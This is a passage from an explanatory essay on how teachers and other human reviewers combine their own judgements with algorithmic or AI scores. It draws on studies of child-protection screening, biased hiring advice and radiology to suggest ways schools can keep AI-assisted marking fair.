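Interviews with 13 workers suggest how they corrected the score. They knew what the caller had just reported, which the score did not take into account. In one case, a family with a long history in county records scored 20, but the caseworker wanted no investigation because the child was already in custody. Many workers also thought the score was too high for families who relied on public services, because the county holds more records about them. Black families are more likely to be in those records, so correcting for this would narrow the racial gap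 even if a worker never considered race. Some workers did consider race, because they believed people report Black families more readily.

In the same county, the score may also have corrected the workers. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) covers reports from 2010 to 2020. Before the score was introduced, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate reports involving Black children. The score reduced that gap by 3.3 points, and the gap in removals from home within three months fell by about 48 per cent. The effects were concentrated among high-risk reports, where the highest scores made an investigation the default. Differences between individual workers also shrank.

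Two of these three researchers helped to develop the score, and their estimate is much larger than the fall of 0.7 points in the table above. They studied a longer period and counted reports instead of children. But the two results are compatible, because they come from different comparisons. Workers with the score had a smaller gap than the score alone would have produced, and probably a smaller one than they would have had without it.

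A randomised trial in Colorado found signs of the same two-way correction. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 children whose cases went to teams of about five workers. A computer randomly chose which families' scores the teams could see. Children whose scores were available had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this difference was only marginally significant. A broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment was also lower for these children, by a statistically significant 0.05 standard deviations.

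Without the score, the teams investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children, but with it they investigated both groups at similar rates. Simulations suggested that following the score automatically would have increased investigations of Hispanic and low-income children, an increase the workers avoided. However, only 170 of the children were Black, so the racial estimates are imprecise, and nobody tried the automatic rule in practice.

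The teams did not investigate more children with high scores. Their notes suggest that a summary of the family's past left them freer to discuss what had changed, who had custody and whether there were other children at home. Most of the benefits came in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills also found that the score reduced disparities more in larger teams.

### Biased hiring advice and double-counted X-rays

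People who reviewed a biased AI's hiring advice did much worse. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for 16 jobs, with the help of simulated language models. Participants with no AI or a neutral one chose white and non-white candidates equally often, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). HR Dive reports that participants with a severely biased AI followed its suggestions about 90 per cent of the time.

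Suppose an AI picks the white candidate in 80 of 100 evenly matched pairs, and people reverse 10 per cent of its choices, whichever candidate it picked. People will then choose the white candidate 74 times, keeping 72 of the AI's 80 white picks and reversing 2 of the other 20. The white candidates' lead falls from 60 (80 to 20) to 48 (74 to 26), so four-fifths of the AI's bias remains.

These participants had little evidence with which to correct the AI. The candidates were equally qualified, so no single recommendation was a mistake, and the bias was visible only in the overall pattern. The Greek teachers, by contrast, had a list of right and wrong answers that contradicted the AI's mark. A reminder about bias may help a little. Bias was 13 per cent lower among participants who first took an implicit association test, as the Italian teachers did before grading.

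Expert knowledge does not guarantee a good result either. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. The predictions helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve the radiologists' diagnoses.

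The researchers identify two errors by radiologists, who gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a shadow raises the odds of disease from even to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow, its agreement is not new evidence. A radiologist who counts it as new multiplies the odds again, to 16 to 1, and becomes 94 per cent sure. In the researchers' model, giving the AI too little weight only loses some of its benefit, but double counting can make a diagnosis worse than it would have been without AI.

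Teachers could make the same mistake. If Mr Hale and the AI both favour long essays and both give one a 15, their agreement may make him more confident in the mark without giving him better grounds for it. The radiology study measured agreement with a panel of five specialists rather than bias between groups, so it is evidence about how people combine judgements but not about whether they do so fairly.

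### Conditions for a successful correction

A corrector has to make different errors from what it corrects. A program that learned to mark from a school's own teachers may share their gap of −0.4, and then no weighting of the two marks will reduce it. A second language model is also a poor check, judging by the test on British psychology essays. The Allegheny workers could correct the score because their errors probably had other causes. The score depended on past records, while the workers also had the new report.

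Different errors usually come from independent information. A teacher who knows that a student was ill has something to add, but one who skims the same essay after seeing the AI's mark has much less. Experience may protect some of this independence. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child-abuse hotline, found that workers who had made such decisions before the algorithm was introduced followed its scores less closely than less experienced colleagues. This does not mean that the more experienced workers made better decisions. But teachers who have never marked without AI may find it harder to notice when the AI is wrong.

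The reviewer also needs a visible standard, such as a rubric or an answer key, to tell when a mark is wrong and to let a colleague distinguish a correction from a preference. This matters most when a reviewer overrides marks more readily for some students than for others. If Mr Hale raises a mark because the essay answers an objection the AI missed, he can point to the paragraph. But if he raises it because the student seems bright, nobody can check whether he would have done the same for Amira.

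Even with a good standard, a small, consistent penalty will not show up in one essay, so someone has to compare results across many cases, as with behaviour plans.

These conditions were drawn from the cases they fit, so the fit is weak evidence for them. The child-protection workers were trained professionals deciding about real families, while the hiring decisions were part of an experiment, and those differences may explain why only the workers resisted the algorithm. A better test would give teachers a marking program with a known bias and vary whether they had a rubric and whether they marked the work before seeing the program's mark.

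### Marking before seeing the AI's mark

The simplest way to keep a teacher's judgement independent is to hide the AI's mark until the teacher has entered their own. Allegheny County uses a similar order. A caseworker assesses the report and makes a recommendation, then runs the score, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

There is no good evidence yet that this order makes decisions fairer. The county did not compare it with the reverse order. In the radiology study, some participants assessed cases without AI before they assessed the same cases with it, and the researchers found no sign that the order affected the quality of diagnoses. Marking first keeps the AI from influencing the teacher's first mark, but the teacher can still combine the two marks badly.

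A more certain advantage is that the school gets a record of both marks. It can then estimate the teacher's gap and the AI's gap separately, and use the formula to see whether combining the marks is likely to help. But if Mr Hale marks all the essays first, the AI saves him no marking time. As a compromise, he could mark a random 20 of his 120 essays before seeing the AI's marks. The school could then add other teachers' samples to the same comparison.

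The school could also require teachers who change the mark to give a reason tied to the rubric. Allegheny supervisors had to document their reasons for rejecting a default investigation, and they still rejected it for 21 per cent of the children concerned. Requiring reasons therefore need not stop reviewers from overriding a default, although a very long form might discourage them.

### Sending disagreements to a third marker

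At Amira's school, a colleague reads any essay on which the teacher and the AI differ by more than two marks. How much of the teacher's bias this removes depends on whether the AI has the same bias.

Suppose the AI's marks are exactly right, while teachers take an average of one mark off Group A's essays and none off Group B's, with a standard deviation of one mark in each group. The rule sends about 16 per cent of Group A's essays and 5 per cent of Group B's to the colleague. If the colleague's mark is fair and replaces the teacher's, the bias falls only from 1 mark to about 0.6, because most of the penalties are too small to trigger the rule. The flags are still informative, because more of them come from Group A, and in nearly all of those the teacher marked lower than the AI.

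Now suppose the AI also takes one mark off Group A, and the disagreements vary as much as before. The two marks agree on average, so the rule flags only about 5 per cent of essays in each group. The bias falls only from 1 mark to 0.95, and the flags don't reveal it because they are equally common in both groups. The school can find a shared bias only by sending the colleague a random sample of essays on which the teacher and the AI agree.

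The colleague should see a typed copy without the name or either mark. Discussion among several people may be better for placements and behaviour plans, where each person may know something different about the student. The evidence from the Colorado teams is encouraging, but five adults can't discuss every essay.

### Choosing who decides each case

Another design is to have either a person or the AI judge alone wherever people combine the two judgements badly. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best arrangement for their X-rays would usually give a case to a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help. For homework, this could mean that software marks the multiple-choice questions and teachers mark the essays. This improves accuracy only if the school knows who is better at each task, and it could still be unfair if one group's work more often went to the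 more biased marker. AI could not be the sole marker for exams that Ofqual regulates.

In *Bidirectional Human–AI Collaboration for Equitable Student Performance Prediction via Deep Uncertainty Learning*, Zong, Zhang and colleagues tested a design that refers only selected cases to people. Their AI predicted whether students on an online science or technology course would fail, pass or get a distinction. It identified students who resembled those it had found hardest to learn from, and sent 15 per cent of cases to online workers, with five workers per case. The workers saw the student's activity, the AI's uncertainty range and the weeks the AI had marked as important.

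A program then combined the six predictions, giving more weight to sources that had proved more reliable, so people did not have to choose for themselves how far to trust the AI. Although the selection did not use age, students aged 35 or over made up 56 per cent of the selected cases, compared with 24 per cent of the course.

The combined predictions were 83 per cent accurate, compared with 79 per cent for the best alternative. On a measure of the difference in error rates between older and younger students, they scored 0.13, against 0.22 for the next fairest method. But the researchers measured gaps only by age, studied a single course, and used online workers instead of teachers. An AI can also be both confident and biased, and this design would not send those cases to anyone.

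### Comparing three sets of marks

The three gaps that a school can measure before buying a program are also worth measuring afterwards, whichever design it chooses. Suppose a comparison with anonymous outside marks shows a gap of −0.4 in teachers' first marks, −0.1 in the AI's marks and −0.35 in the final marks. Teachers have then moved only a sixth of the way towards the AI, so a fairer AI would make little difference unless teachers gave it more weight.

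If the final gap is −0.5, it is worse than either of the others. Teachers could not produce that result by giving the AI's marks the same weight for every student, so they probably accept low AI marks more readily for one group, or high AI marks more readily for the other. The school should then check which marks teachers changed, in which direction and for whom, rather than replace the software, which would not solve the problem.
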